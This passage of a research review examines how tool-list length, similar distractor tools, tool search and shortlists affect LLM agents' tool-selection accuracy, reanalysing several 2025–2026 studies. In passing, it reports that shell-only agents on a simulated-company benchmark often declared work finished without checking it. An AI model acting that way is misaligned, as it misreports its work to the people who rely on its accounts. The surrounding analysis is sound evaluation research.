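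On a standard benchmark of function calls, four models made more errors when a request fell between two tools, meaning that the hidden state was about equally close to both tool vectors. Given one wrong call and one right call, this signal would identify the wrong one 61 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The formula predicts the same pattern, since a distractor with almost the same score as the right tool has a weight close to 1. However, each model made only 13 to 61 errors, and the result is a correlation. A separate program given only the request could usually predict the right tool about as well as the hidden states, so some of these errors may come from ambiguous requests rather than similar tools.

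Wu and colleagues also report that steering fails between near-synonyms. It never turned `send_email` into `send_message`, which they attribute to the tools' nearly parallel vectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their method mainly changes the first token of the name, and both names begin with `send`. Steering between `get_weather` and `fetch_weather`, which mean the same but begin differently, worked in half the trials. In a larger and more convincing test, with ten similar tools per request, steering succeeded for 47 to 57 percent of the most similar third of pairs and 67 to 84 percent of the least similar third. Similar tools do seem harder to tell apart inside these models, but the researchers did not test whether a longer list makes the models' own choices worse.

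### Choosing without a menu

An agent with only a shell has no distractors on its list, so in the formula m is 0 and p is 1. The model still has to decide which command to write in the shell. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested commands on a machine with 482 installed programs. There are 112 million ways to connect three of those programs in a row, as the ticket-closing script does with `curl` and `jq`, even before the model chooses any options or file names.

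Almost none of these combinations is a serious competitor. The model was trained on many real commands and gives most nonsensical ones a negligible probability, so mw can be small even though m is enormous. The commands that do compete are again near-duplicates. In the version-control program git, `git reset --soft` keeps a programmer's uncommitted changes and `git reset --hard` discards them. In a typed catalogue, the author can give the two operations clearly different names and explain the danger in the description, whereas a model using a shell has to rely on its training or look up the difference.

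Some wrong commands are easy to catch. *Look Before You Leap* describes a checker for commands that name a missing program, break the shell's syntax or use an option that doesn't exist. The checker detected 95.8 percent of these commands but also rejected 10 percent of valid ones. Even without a checker, such mistakes usually produce an error message, and the agent can try again. Both git commands are valid, so this kind of check would accept either one.

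Relying on training also has drawbacks. A model's training data covers git well but may not include a company's own command-line program, and a bare shell adds no description of that program to the model's context. If extra exposure affects commands as it affected the language-detection API, models will also tend to use the programs that appeared most often in their training data, even when a better one is available.

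In experiments by Mak and colleagues, types of failure differed more between benchmarks than between tool interfaces. On the benchmark that simulates a software company, agents with a shell most often failed by declaring the work finished without checking it.

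## Does accuracy fall when tools are added and the task stays the same?

An agent with 100 tools usually differs from an agent with 10 in other ways too. It may have harder jobs, longer instructions or more services to deal with. To isolate the effect of the list's length, an experimenter has to give the same model the same tasks, always include the tools each task needs, and vary only the extra tools. The model also has to receive the whole list. The score should depend on whether the model completed the task, because a longer list may contain a second tool that works as well as the intended one.

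*AgentWeave* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2026) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters 48 tasks under several conditions, including all 16 tools, a random 8, and the 8 most similar to the request. The model completed no tasks in any of these three conditions, so comparing them can't show whether a longer list lowers accuracy. The random selection also kept all of a task's original functions only 10 percent of the time, so in most cases it may have removed something the model needed.

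### Lists of 5 to 3,000 tools

*RGFC* (Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) tests the widest range of list sizes. The researchers took requests from three existing datasets, where each request needs one tool call or none. They placed the right tool in lists of increasing length and drew the other tools at random from the same dataset. For example, one user asks for a random password. The five-tool list includes `generate_random_password`, a loan calculator and a note-taking tool. The ten-tool list happens to include `generate_password` as well. The researchers ran six small open models, most of them with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

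A program checked each call in three stages:

1. The call names a tool that is on the list.
2. The arguments fit that tool's schema.
3. The values of the arguments come from the user's request.

These are the shares of calls that passed all three at the first attempt, averaged over the models:

| Tools on the list | Berkeley leaderboard | Glaive | Tool-Call-Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 69% | 68% |
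| 20 | 70% | 66% | 66% |
| 40 | 60% | 64% | 63% |
| 50 | 27% | 62% | 64% |
| 100 | 13% | 24% | 19% |
| 500 | 7% | 22% | 10% |
| 3,000 | not tested | 27% | not tested |

The collapse that Garimella and colleagues attribute to the growing number of tools competing in the prompt may instead have come from truncation. The software that ran the models almost certainly cut off every prompt at 8,192 tokens. For lists of 100 tools or more, the average prompt was exactly 8,192 tokens in two of the datasets, with no variation, and 8,184 in the third. But 500 definitions can't take up the same space as 100, and 3,000 definitions would have fewer than three tokens each.

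The scores drop at list lengths that fit this explanation. Judging by the prompts for short lists, each tool took up roughly 180 tokens in the Berkeley data and 130 in the other two datasets, so about 45 Berkeley tools would fit, or a little over 60 from either of the others. The Berkeley score falls sharply between 40 and 50 tools, and the other two between 50 and 100. With longer lists, the right tool was often missing from the text the model received. The Glaive score then stays flat from 100 tools to 3,000, as it might if the extra tools never reached the model.

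So only the top of the table tests the effect of list length. Going from 5 tools to 40 lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points, though even with 40 tools, some of the longest Berkeley prompts may have been cut off at the end.

The truncation also makes it harder to interpret where calls go wrong. As the lists grew, more calls failed at the first check because the models named a tool that was not on the list, and fewer got far enough to fail because of their arguments. One would expect a model to guess a name if it couldn't see the right definition, but to pick the wrong listed tool if it only found it harder to choose from a long list.

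The three checks don't catch a wrong choice among listed tools. Calls to `generate_password` and `generate_random_password` both pass the first check. In one experiment, Garimella and colleagues answered each failed call with "No" and let the model try up to 15 times. The share of calls that named a listed tool rose from about two thirds to between 88 and 99 percent, depending on the dataset. But agreement with the reference call, which depends on choosing the right tool, rose only from 0.51 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. The extra attempts used about seven times as many tokens.

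### Similar tools and random tools

Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair test in an appendix to *SLCA-GRPO*, a paper mainly about a way of training models to use tools. They started with 4,000 tasks, with an average of about five tools each, and added distractors from a pool of 1,568 until each list reached a set size. The tools that the reference solution used always stayed on the list. They drew the distractors at random in one version, and in the other they chose the tools whose descriptions were most similar to those of the right tools.

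They tested three models after training. The scores below are for the versions trained with their own method:

| List | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, about 5 tools | 76.5% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| 20, random distractors | 66.4% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| 50, random distractors | 58.5% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| 20, similar distractors | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.4% |
| 50, similar distractors | 32.1% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

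The experiment continued to 100 and 150 tools, but the set of tasks changed at those sizes because Zhan and colleagues skipped any task whose prompt exceeded the context limit. With 150 random tools, this removed 89 percent of the tasks. With 50 tools, it removed only 3 percent with random distractors and 5 percent with similar distractors, so the comparison is sound up to that size.

Random distractors lowered the scores by 12 to 18 points at 50 tools. Similar distractors lowered them far more, and prompt length can't explain the difference, because the prompts with similar tools were shorter. At 50 tools they averaged 8,500 tokens, compared with 11,100 for random ones. All three models also did worse with 20 similar tools than with 150 random ones, though the prompts with 150 random tools were more than six times as long. This last comparison is loose because few tasks were left at 150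 tools.

Most of the loss came from the first few similar tools. The 7B model lost 40 points when the list grew from about 5 tools to 20, then another 4 as it grew to 50. The choice model in the previous section would predict this pattern, because Zhan and colleagues added the closest matches first. Fitting the choice model's formula to the 7B model's scores gives the first 15 or so similar tools an average weight of about 0.07 and the next 30 about 0.008, close to the weight of a random tool. These weights are rough, because the fit treats each task as a single choice and attributes every lost point to the tool list.

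However, some of the tool calls that lost points probably did the user no harm. The score depends on agreement with a reference solution, including the names of the tools. Zhan and colleagues give an example elsewhere in their paper, in which a user asks where an order is and the reference solution calls `get_order_status`. The model calls `get_order_history` instead, which shows that the order is out for delivery, and its answer to the user is correct. The tool call still gets a negative score. The researchers acknowledge that their scoring can undervalue valid alternatives, and selecting the most similar tools as distractors will add many such alternatives. The result for random distractors is therefore the better estimate of real harm, and the result for similar ones is a rough upper bound.

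*ToolMATH* (2026) reports the same pattern in multi-step mathematics problems. Accuracy fell as problems needed more steps, even when the list included all the right tools. Distractors similar to those tools made the fall steeper, especially in long chains of steps.

An agent may also be drawn to the wrong tool for reasons other than a similar description. Babu and Iyer included "premature" tools among the distractors in their 100-tool catalogue, such as `update_event` before the agent knows which event to update. The task may well need that tool two steps later, so a builder can't remove it from the list for the whole task, and a fair test has to keep it.

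### Large models that did better with more tools

K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025), in *InData*, found that a longer list could help. They wanted agents to analyse sensitive data without running code of their own, so they built 100 small tools for working with tables, such as `get_mean` and `filter_rows`. An easy question needs up to three calls, and a hard one often needs more than 15. In one experiment, they compared the full catalogue with a "sufficient" set that contained only the tools from one verified solution to the question:

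| Model | Easy, sufficient set | Easy, all 100 | Hard, sufficient set | Hard, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.0% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1% | 94.5% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6% | 93.7% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 97.3% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| Hermes-2-Pro 7B | 43.0% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| xLAM-2 3B | 56.0% | 46.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| Jamba Reasoning 3B | 24.3% | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
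| xLAM-2 1B | 42.8% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The gains for the large models on easy questions are too big to be due to chance. For gpt-oss-120b, the 6.3-point gain is about 30 more correct answers out of 477. K and colleagues conclude that large models can handle a long tool list and benefit from the flexibility, while small models do better with less to read and fewer tools to choose from.

Flexibility is a plausible explanation, but the way the researchers made the sufficient sets also suggests that the sets may lack tools for looking at the table. The sets came from runs in which gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-Next-80B received a correct Python solution and five sample rows from the table as hints, so the model didn't need to look at the table first. In the experiment itself, the models had only the question and the tools.

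One easy question asks for the highest water use per person recorded for Japan. It gives the name of the water-use column but not the name of the column that lists countries. A sufficient set for it might contain `filter_rows`, `get_max` and the tool that reports the answer. If the model guesses that the column is called `Nation`, it gets an error. With all 100 tools it can look up the name with `get_columns`, but with the sufficient set it can only guess again. The researchers also tested the effect of wrong column names. They made small changes to the column names in the hard questions, such as replacing an underscore with a space, and gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 69.6 to 61.0 percent, even with every tool available.

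If missing inspection tools were the whole explanation, the full catalogue should help most on easy questions, which have the smallest sets. It did for Qwen3-30B and for gpt-oss-120b, whose gain shrank from 6.3 points on easy questions to 3.1 on medium and 0.2 on hard ones. But gpt-oss-20b gained about 5 points at every level, and Qwen3-Next-80B gained most on hard questions. For those two, the more general kind of flexibility probably matters as well, because a long analysis can follow many routes and the sufficient set leaves only about one.

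The choice of questions may also have favoured the condition with the full catalogue and the hints, because the comparison uses only questions that gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-Next-80B had already answered under that condition. This can't be the main cause of the result, since the two models that played no part in the selection improved by similar amounts on easy questions.

Many of the extra tools were useful, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of distractors. It shows that for these four models, having more ways to solve the problem usually helped more than having a short list. An experimenter could measure the effect of distractors alone by adding 90 tools that can't help with tables, such as weather and calendar tools.

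The small models had the same useful extra tools and still did worse. Hermes-2-Pro's fall from 43 percent to zero on easy questions seems to reflect a failure to handle the long prompt more than poor choices. Size may not be the only reason, since three of the four small models are specialised for calling tools. The comparison leaves out the small general-purpose Qwen3 models that K and colleagues tested elsewhere in the paper, and a good recent model of the same size might cope better.

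### "Tool overload" in a searchable library

*Beyond Static Tools* uses the term "Tool Overload Phenomenon" for its finding that 500 scientific tools did not reliably beat 100. It tested three models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B) on four sciences with two ways of searching the tool library, which makes 24 combinations. Accuracy was lower with 500 tools than with 100 in 18 of the combinations, and it fell by about 2 points on average across all 24. The largest loss was nearly 12 points, for Qwen2.5-7B on materials science.

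The paper suggests that, besides the right tool being crowded out, the model finds it harder to choose among similar tools, a difficulty the paper compares to "choice paralysis". But the system shows the model only the three best matches for each search, whether the library holds 100 tools or 500. The extra 400 tools could therefore affect the result only by changing which three the search returned.

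A larger library could reduce accuracy because the search might miss the right tool, or because it might return the right tool with two others that resemble it more closely than before. The accuracy figures don't distinguish between these effects. Searching for one step of the problem at a time usually gave better results than searching with the whole question, which suggests that search quality matters a good deal. Yet even with step-by-step search, accuracy fell in 9 of the 12 combinations as the library grew. This is evidence about how hard it is to search a crowded library, and we can learn little from it about what happens when a model reads 500 definitions.

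### Older figures and rules of thumb

Two older figures still shape the discussion. One is a fall in accuracy from 43 to 2 percent as an agent went from 4 tools to 51. We can't tell from those numbers alone whether the tasks and instructions stayed the same, and connecting new services to an agent usually means adding instructions too. The fall is also much steeper than any in the table from Zhan and colleagues. Their 7B model kept about 80 percent of its original score with 50 random tools and 44 percent with 50 similar ones, whereas a drop from 43 to 2 keeps less than 5 percent. A task with several steps could produce such a steep fall: in the choice model, five steps and a weight of about 0.02 for each distractor would be enough. But this is one result about one agent, and we can't use it to predict how 51 tools would affect a current model.

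The other figure comes from *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025), which reports that a model chose the right tool about 13 percent of the time with every definition in its prompt and 43 percent of the time when a search step first picked out a few. This comparison does not isolate the effect of having fewer wrong tools, because the search step also shortens the prompt, changes which tools remain and can lose the right one. The search step keeps the tools most similar to the request, so the remaining wrong tools are probably harder than average to rule out, which makes the gain more striking. Still, 43 percent is a low score. The next section considers whether filtering works as well for stronger models.

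These experiments give little support to advice about how many tools to offer. In 2025, OpenAI suggested aiming for fewer than 20 at once. Garimella and colleagues' small models scored only 2 or 3 points lower with 20 random tools than with 5, and K and colleagues' large models did better with 100 than with a handful. But the models that Zhan and colleagues tested had already lost about half of their score by the time they had 20 similar tools. A limit of 20 is therefore too high in some cases and lower than necessary in others.

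OpenAI's 2025 cap of 128 tools per request limits what the service accepts, and staying below it doesn't mean a model will choose tools well. The Model Context Protocol project's threshold is a share of the context window, so it better measures how much context the tools use. Neither limit accounts for how similar the tools are, so a list of six near-identical email tools would satisfy both.

### How much a stronger model helps

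Zhan and colleagues tested three models that differ in size and generation. Their results suggest that better models lose less accuracy with irrelevant tools, but hardly any less with similar ones. With 50 random tools, accuracy fell by 18 points for the 3B model, 15 for the 7B model and 12 for the newer 8B model. With 50 similar tools, it fell by 44, 45 and 42 points.

The second result has two possible explanations. The differences in ability between these models may be too small to help with fine distinctions between tools. Or many of the similar tools may work equally well, in which case greater ability would not raise the score, because the task doesn't specify which of them the reference solution used. The second explanation is more reassuring for users, and the order-tracking example shows that it is at least partly correct.

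Extra tools unrelated to the task probably reduce a strong model's accuracy only slightly. The evidence is indirect, because the large models in K and colleagues' experiment improved with a catalogue in which many of the extra tools were useful, and none of these studies included a controlled test of the leading models of late 2026. But similar tools can reduce accuracy. The paired email tools in the previous section showed that the name of a single argument can still mislead recent models, at least when they do little or no reasoning. A builder with a strong model and a long list of tools should therefore look for overlapping tools, and merge them or make their differences explicit, before cutting the list to a particular number.

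## Does showing only a few tools at a time solve the problem?

A developer whose agent needs many tools can still show the model only a few at a time. Most tool definitions stay out of the model's context until the model searches for them. This reliably saves context. Whether it also improves accuracy depends on how well the model performs with the full list and how often the search finds the right tool.

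### How tool search works

Suppose the helpdesk agent is connected to 200 tools and a user asks it to close a ticket. In the system that Anthropic's *Tool search tool* documents, the task goes through these steps:

1. The scaffold sends all 200 definitions to Anthropic with the request but marks most of them as deferred. Only the search tool and the few unmarked tools enter the model's context.
2. The model writes a query. One version of the search tool takes a text pattern such as `.*ticket.*`, which matches anything containing "ticket". The other takes ordinary words, such as "close support ticket", and ranks tools with BM25, a standard formula that scores a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight.
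3. Anthropic's servers compare the query with the names, descriptions and arguments of the deferred tools. They return up to five matches, unless the model asks for a different number.
4. The full definitions of the matches join the conversation after the existing text, which keeps the prompt cache intact.
5. The model picks one of the tools and calls it as usual. It can use the others later without searching again.

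A request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools. Anthropic advises builders to keep the three to five most-used tools visible from the start, so common jobs don't need a search.

Systems differ in how much they tell the model about the tools it can't see. In OpenAI's version, released in March 2026, the model starts with a lightweight list of the available tools and looks up definitions as it needs them, according to *Introducing GPT-5.4*. Claude Code has tool search on by default and loads tool names and each server's instructions at the start of a session, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A developer who uses Anthropic's search tool directly has to supply such an overview, for example by telling the model that it can search for Slack and GitHub tools. Otherwise, the model has to guess which tools exist. Some scaffolds defer definitions only when there are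 many. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Hermes does so once the definitions from MCP servers and plugins would exceed 10 percent of the context window.

### Accuracy with and without tool search

Anthropic ran internal tests on large libraries of MCP tools, with and without tool search. Tool search raised accuracy from 49 to 74 percent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. It removed about half of Opus 4's failures and 42 percent of Opus 4.5's, so the newer model gained fewer points mainly because it had fewer failures to remove. Anthropic gave few details of the tests, and the comparison can't separate the effect of a shorter prompt from that of fewer irrelevant tools.

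Both models date from 2025. Anthropic's current documentation lists newer models up to Fable 5.2 but gives no accuracy figures for them. It also excludes Opus 4, so the larger gain was measured on a model that can no longer use the feature. The documentation warns that Claude chooses tools less accurately when it has more than 30 to 50 of them, but it doesn't name a model or a test.

OpenAI got a different result with GPT-5.4, a 2026 model. It tested the model on 250 tasks from MCP Atlas, a benchmark by the data company Scale AI, with all 36 of its servers connected. Tool search cut total token use by 47 percent and left accuracy the same. GPT-5.4 scores 67.2 percent on MCP Atlas, so it had room to improve. Perhaps the long list wasn't causing many of its failures, or perhaps tool search prevented some wrong choices but missed needed tools just as often. The first explanation fits the earlier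 evidence that large models cope well with long lists, but OpenAI's totals don't rule out the second.

Tzolov (2025), in *Smart Tool Selection*, tried tool search on models from three companies, though only with one task and a few manual runs. The user asked what to wear in Amsterdam that day and which clothing shops were open. Three of the 28 tools were relevant, for the time, the weather and the shops. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all completed the task with and without tool search, and used 34 to 64 percent fewer tokens with it. Tool search usually added a request or two, because a model might look for the clock first, then the weather tool, then the shops.

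Savings in tokens can be much larger than savings in money. In the comparison with the smallest saving, GPT-5 mini used 34 percent fewer tokens with tool search, reading 2,995 fewer but writing 526 more. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, six times as much for GPT-5.4. At that ratio, the run with tool search would have cost about 1 percent more than the run without it. The extra output may have been chance, since there were so few runs. But caching would also shrink the saving in money, because it already makes repeated definitions cheap.

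### A hidden tool cannot be chosen

If the search misses the right tool, a better model can't choose it. Let R be the search's recall, which here means the probability that the shortlist contains the right tool. Let a be the probability that the model picks the right tool when it is on the shortlist. Then the chance of getting one step right is

P = R × a

With a recall of 0.65 and a selection accuracy of 0.95, a one-tool step succeeds 62 percent of the time. A task with two such steps succeeds 38 percent of the time if the steps are independent. Most of the failures come from the search, since even a model that always chose correctly from the shortlist would finish only 42 percent of the two-step tasks.

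The same tool search can help a weak model and harm a strong one, because the recall it needs depends on how accurate the model is without it. If the model picks the right tool from the complete list with probability p, the formula implies that search improves accuracy only if R is greater than p/a. With a at 0.95 again, a model that is right 60 percent of the time with the complete list benefits once recall passes 63 percent, but a model that is right 90 percent of the time needs recall of about 95 percent.

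This assumes a single search, but agents can usually search again. If a second query finds the right tool in half the cases where the first failed, recall rises from 0.65 to 0.825, and success on two steps rises from 38 to 61 percent. *ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user planning a holiday in Thailand asks for scuba diving sites and top-tier places to stay. The model's first search returns a tool for dive sites and two for Thai oil prices, but nothing for lodging. The model then searches for accommodation and finds an Airbnb tool.

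The model could recover there because it could easily tell that it still had no lodging tool. A search that returns a plausible but wrong tool is more dangerous. Suppose the helpdesk's tool for closing tickets is called `resolve_case`, and its description never mentions tickets. A search for "close support ticket" may then return `archive_ticket`, and the model has little reason to look further. Anthropic's search returns an empty list when nothing matches, so the model can tell that it should try other words. To make such misses rarer, Anthropic recommends writing descriptions in the words users use for their tasks.

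### How long should the shortlist be?

A longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right tool, but it also gives the model more wrong ones to choose from. Researchers at Meta proposed a way to score this trade-off, called bits-over-random, in *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It compares a search with a random draw of the same number of tools:

bits-over-random = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

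P_obs is how often the search's shortlist contains a suitable tool, and P_rand is how often a random shortlist of the same length would. If K is the length of the shortlist, N the size of the inventory and only one tool is suitable, P_rand is K/N. If r tools are suitable, it is one minus the chance that a random draw misses them all:

P_rand = 1 − C(N − r, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Each bit means the search is twice as good as chance.

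*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) applied the score to 370 functions from the Berkeley leaderboard, ranked with BM25. The top 20 contained the right function for 87.5 percent of requests, and a random 20 would contain it for 5.4 percent, so the search scores 4.0 bits. The top 50 contained it for 90.8 percent, but a random 50 would contain it for 13.5 percent, so the score falls to 2.7 bits. Doubling the length of a shortlist lowers the score by about one bit unless the extra tools make it noticeably more likely to include the right one.

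Showing the complete list always scores zero, since a random draw of every tool would also include the right one. *The 99% Success Paradox* links this score to the wrong choices that Anthropic reports in agents with many tools. But bits-over-random measures the search, not the model's choice. The large models in K and colleagues' experiment answered more than 90 percent of easy questions with all 100 tools visible, even though that scores zero. The score can also fall when the model's choice gets easier. A perfect search that shows 5 of 58 tools scores 3.5 bits if one tool is suitable, but only 1.7 bits if four are.

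Repantis and colleagues also used the score to train a small program that sets the length of the shortlist for each request. The program goes down the ranked tools and decides after each one whether to stop. Its reward is log₂(N/K), less a small penalty for each step, if the shortlist contains the right tool, and zero if it doesn't. With 370 tools, the reward before the penalty is 8.5 bits for finding the right tool with a list of one and 6.2 bits with a list of five. The program therefore learns to stop early when the first match looks good and to continue when the scores are unclear.

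They then gave the shortlists to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had to pick exactly one tool for each of 120 requests:

| Shortlist | Average length | Contains the right tool | Right choice when it does | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 1.0 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Adaptive | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five | 5.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, and in it the fixed five are slightly ahead of the adaptive list, by only about two requests out of 120. Repantis and colleagues emphasize the fourth column, where the adaptive list scores 93.1 percent and the fixed five score 87.1 percent. Each figure in that column covers only the requests where the shortlist contained the right tool, and a shorter list tends to contain it on the easier requests. Always showing one tool gets a perfect score in that column and the worst score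 overall.

The two methods differ more on the 23 requests for which BM25 ranked the right tool second to fifth. The fixed list of five always included the right tool, and Claude chose it 61 percent of the time. The adaptive list included it 62 percent of the time, and when it did, Claude chose it 77 percent of the time, so Claude chose the right tool for about 48 percent of these requests overall. Some of Claude's mistakes may have been harmless, since the 370 functions include both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`. Claude never received all 370 functions, so the experiment didn't test whether any of these shortlists is better than the complete list.

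Improving the search seems to matter more than changing how many results it returns. When Repantis and colleagues replaced BM25 with a small embedding model, which compares texts by meaning instead of shared words, the top five functions contained the right one 97.5 percent of the time. The adaptive program also depends on a good ranking. On another benchmark, BM25 ranked the right tool first for only a third of requests, partly because the right tool for a question about time dilation could have a name like `reflect_notes`. As a result, the program showed an average of 81 of the 100 candidates.

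### Showing only the next tool

Even a search that finds every relevant tool can return some that the agent shouldn't use yet. Babu and Iyer propose Causal Minimal Tool Filtering, which selects tools by what they make possible instead of by their descriptions. Each tool has a contract that lists the information it requires, R, and the information it produces, E. An agent that knows s can use a tool if s contains R, and afterwards it knows s ∪ E. A program looks for the shortest chain of tools that leads from s to the user's goal and shows the model only the first tool in that chain. After each call, the program updates s and repeats the search.

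In their example, a user wants to move tomorrow's dentist appointment to 4 PM. The agent starts with the date, a description of the event and the new time. It can't call `update_event` without an event ID, which `search_events` produces, so the filter shows `search_events` first and `update_event` second. A search for calendar tools would probably also return `delete_event` and `create_event`, and calling `create_event` could leave the user with two appointments.

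Babu and Iyer's experiment with 100 tools was a test of this filter, on 102 simulated tasks with calendars, email and files. These are the averages across the four models:

| Tools the model sees | Tools per step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Top five by keyword | 5 | 0.61 | 2.36 | 4,407 |
| Top ten by keyword | 10 | 0.72 | 1.93 | 5,039 |
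| Every tool the agent has the information to use | 5.7 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| Every tool on the shortest chain | 1.9 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| Only the next tool on the chain | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2,405 |

The keyword filters did worse than no filter. One possible reason is low recall, since five or ten keyword matches can leave out the tool the agent needs. The models in this experiment also had no search tool to find it.

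In the fourth row, the models completed fewer tasks than with all 100 tools, and recall can't explain why. The right next tool was always visible, among fewer than six on average, because it is always one that the agent has the information to use. Perhaps the tools for later steps help a model plan. If `update_event` is visible, a model can infer from the required event ID that it should search for the event first. If `update_event` is hidden and `create_event` is visible, creating a new event may look like the way to change the time. Babu and Iyer did not test this explanation, but the result is clear evidence that a shorter list can be worse even when it includes the right tool.

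The causal filter's score of 0.99 should be heavily discounted, because the researchers wrote the contracts by hand and gave the filter each task's goal in the same terms. The filter therefore does the planning before the model sees anything. The model gets one tool and only has to call it with suitable arguments. A conventional program that followed the chain and used a model only to fill in the arguments might do just as well. The fifth row is more interesting, because the models sometimes had a choice of tools and still completed 99% of the tasks.

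Stronger models had little to gain, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite already completed every task with all 100 tools visible. Nova 2 Pro Preview improved from 0.83 to 1.00, and Claude 3.5 Haiku improved from 0.48 to 0.94. Sonnet 4 benefited mainly by using fewer tokens, which fell from 24,858 to 1,819 per task.

Premature calls, in which an agent sends, updates, shares or deletes something before it should, were rare even with all tools visible, averaging 0.03 per task. Most came from Nova 2 Lite, which averaged 0.11. A single premature email can do real harm, so preventing these calls may still be worthwhile. But their low rate suggests that most of the wrong calls in this experiment had other causes.

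Showing one tool at a time is also fragile outside a simulation, because the agent can't see an alternative if the tool fails or its contract is wrong. Babu and Iyer suggest adding recovery tools when a call fails or the agent's state is uncertain. The method also requires a goal that someone can write down as a set of facts, which is possible for moving an appointment but not for finding out why customers are leaving.

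### Searching thousands of tools

Dai and colleagues tested whether search still works when the library is very large. They used StableToolBench, a benchmark built on the marketplace APIs that Qin and colleagues collected, and trained small models to search it in up to eight rounds. Each query returns five tools, and after the last round the model lists the tools the task needs. Their training method, ToolSearcher, rewards a query for finding a needed tool that earlier queries missed, and rewards the final list only if the searches found every needed tool.

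They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed tools that the task needed and the share of needed tools that the model listed. A perfect list scores 1. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, before and after the training:

| Tools in the library | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.573 | 0.700 |
| 8,000 | 0.520 | 0.651 |
| 16,000 | 0.408 | 0.531 |

Training raised the score by 0.12 to 0.13 at every size but did not make the decline less steep. After training, the model listed exactly the right tools for 48 percent of requests with 4,000 tools and 32 percent with 16,000. As in *Beyond Static Tools*, the number of tools per search stayed the same, so the decline reflects the larger library.

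With 16,000 tools, another trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, found 68 percent of the needed tools in its searches and included 51 percent in its final lists. So the searches missed 32 percent of the needed tools, and the model left out another 17 percent that it had found.

Larger models without this training did only slightly better. With 16,000 tools, GPT-5.5 scored 0.569 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.560, compared with 0.531 for the trained 4-billion-parameter model. All of them depend on the same kind of search engine, which may limit what a better model can achieve. The scoring may also account for part of the decline, because a larger library contains more valid alternatives that the benchmark counts as errors. In the Thailand example, the second search returned two Airbnb tools named `get_top_tier_stays_filter`, and the benchmark accepts only one of them.

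The trained Qwen3-4B scored slightly higher with 20 tools per search (0.540) than with 5 (0.531), but much lower with 40 (0.412). Dai and colleagues suggest that the longer lists contained too many distractors. If their usual limit of 30,000 tokens per run applied here, some runs may also have reached it, since several searches returning 40 tool definitions each could use that many tokens.

Better searching can also help an agent complete its tasks. On AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 457 APIs, Dai and colleagues passed each search model's list of tools to GPT-5 mini, which wrote a program to carry out the task. GPT-5 mini completed 15.2 percent of the tasks with lists from the untrained Qwen3-4B and 37.2 percent with lists from the trained version. They did not test GPT-5 mini with all 457 APIs, so the results don't show whether it needed a shortlist at all.

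## Does a shell outperform a catalogue of specialised tools?

A developer can replace a long list of typed tools with a shell instead of shortening or searching the list. In the most direct comparison so far, agents with only a shell scored about 25 points higher than agents with only typed tools on one benchmark and 6 points higher on another, and they used fewer tokens. However, many of the tasks required running programs, which the typed tools could not do, so the result is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of tools.

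### Five ways to give an agent its tools

Mak and colleagues, at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, gave the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 through five interfaces:

- Typed tools only: the model calls each tool directly.
- Shell only.
- Shell and typed tools together.
- Shell with saved tools: the agent starts with a shell and a directory that persists from one task to the next. Its prompt encourages it to save reusable scripts there.
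- Programmatic tool calling: the model writes Python programs that can call the typed tools but have no shell and no other way to act.

The task text, the base prompt and the rules for stopping were the same throughout. Only the last two interfaces came with extra instructions.

The tasks came from two benchmarks. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a small software company that uses GitLab for code, ownCloud for files, Plane for project management and Rocket.Chat for messages. Language models play the agent's coworkers. In one task, the agent fills in part of a tax form from the company's records and asks the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Mak and colleagues wrote 60 typed tools for the benchmark's 175 tasks and used them to run 174.

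*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) has 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The agent works with a shared folder that holds 166 files on average. Of the tasks, 422 require only a written answer. In one, the agent has to work out a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a valuation model and a set of annual accounts. The typed catalogue for this benchmark has 20 tools, but some cover a whole application. A single `sheets` tool, for example, handles many spreadsheet operations.

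On TheAgentCompany, the score gives credit for each checkpoint the agent passes. Tokens and cost are averages per task:

| Interface | Opus 4.8 score (95% interval) | Opus 4.8 tokens, cost | GPT-5.5 score (95% interval) | GPT-5.5 tokens, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% (38.7–51.0) | 945,000, $1.20 | 45.3% (39.3–51.3) | 465,000, $0.66 |
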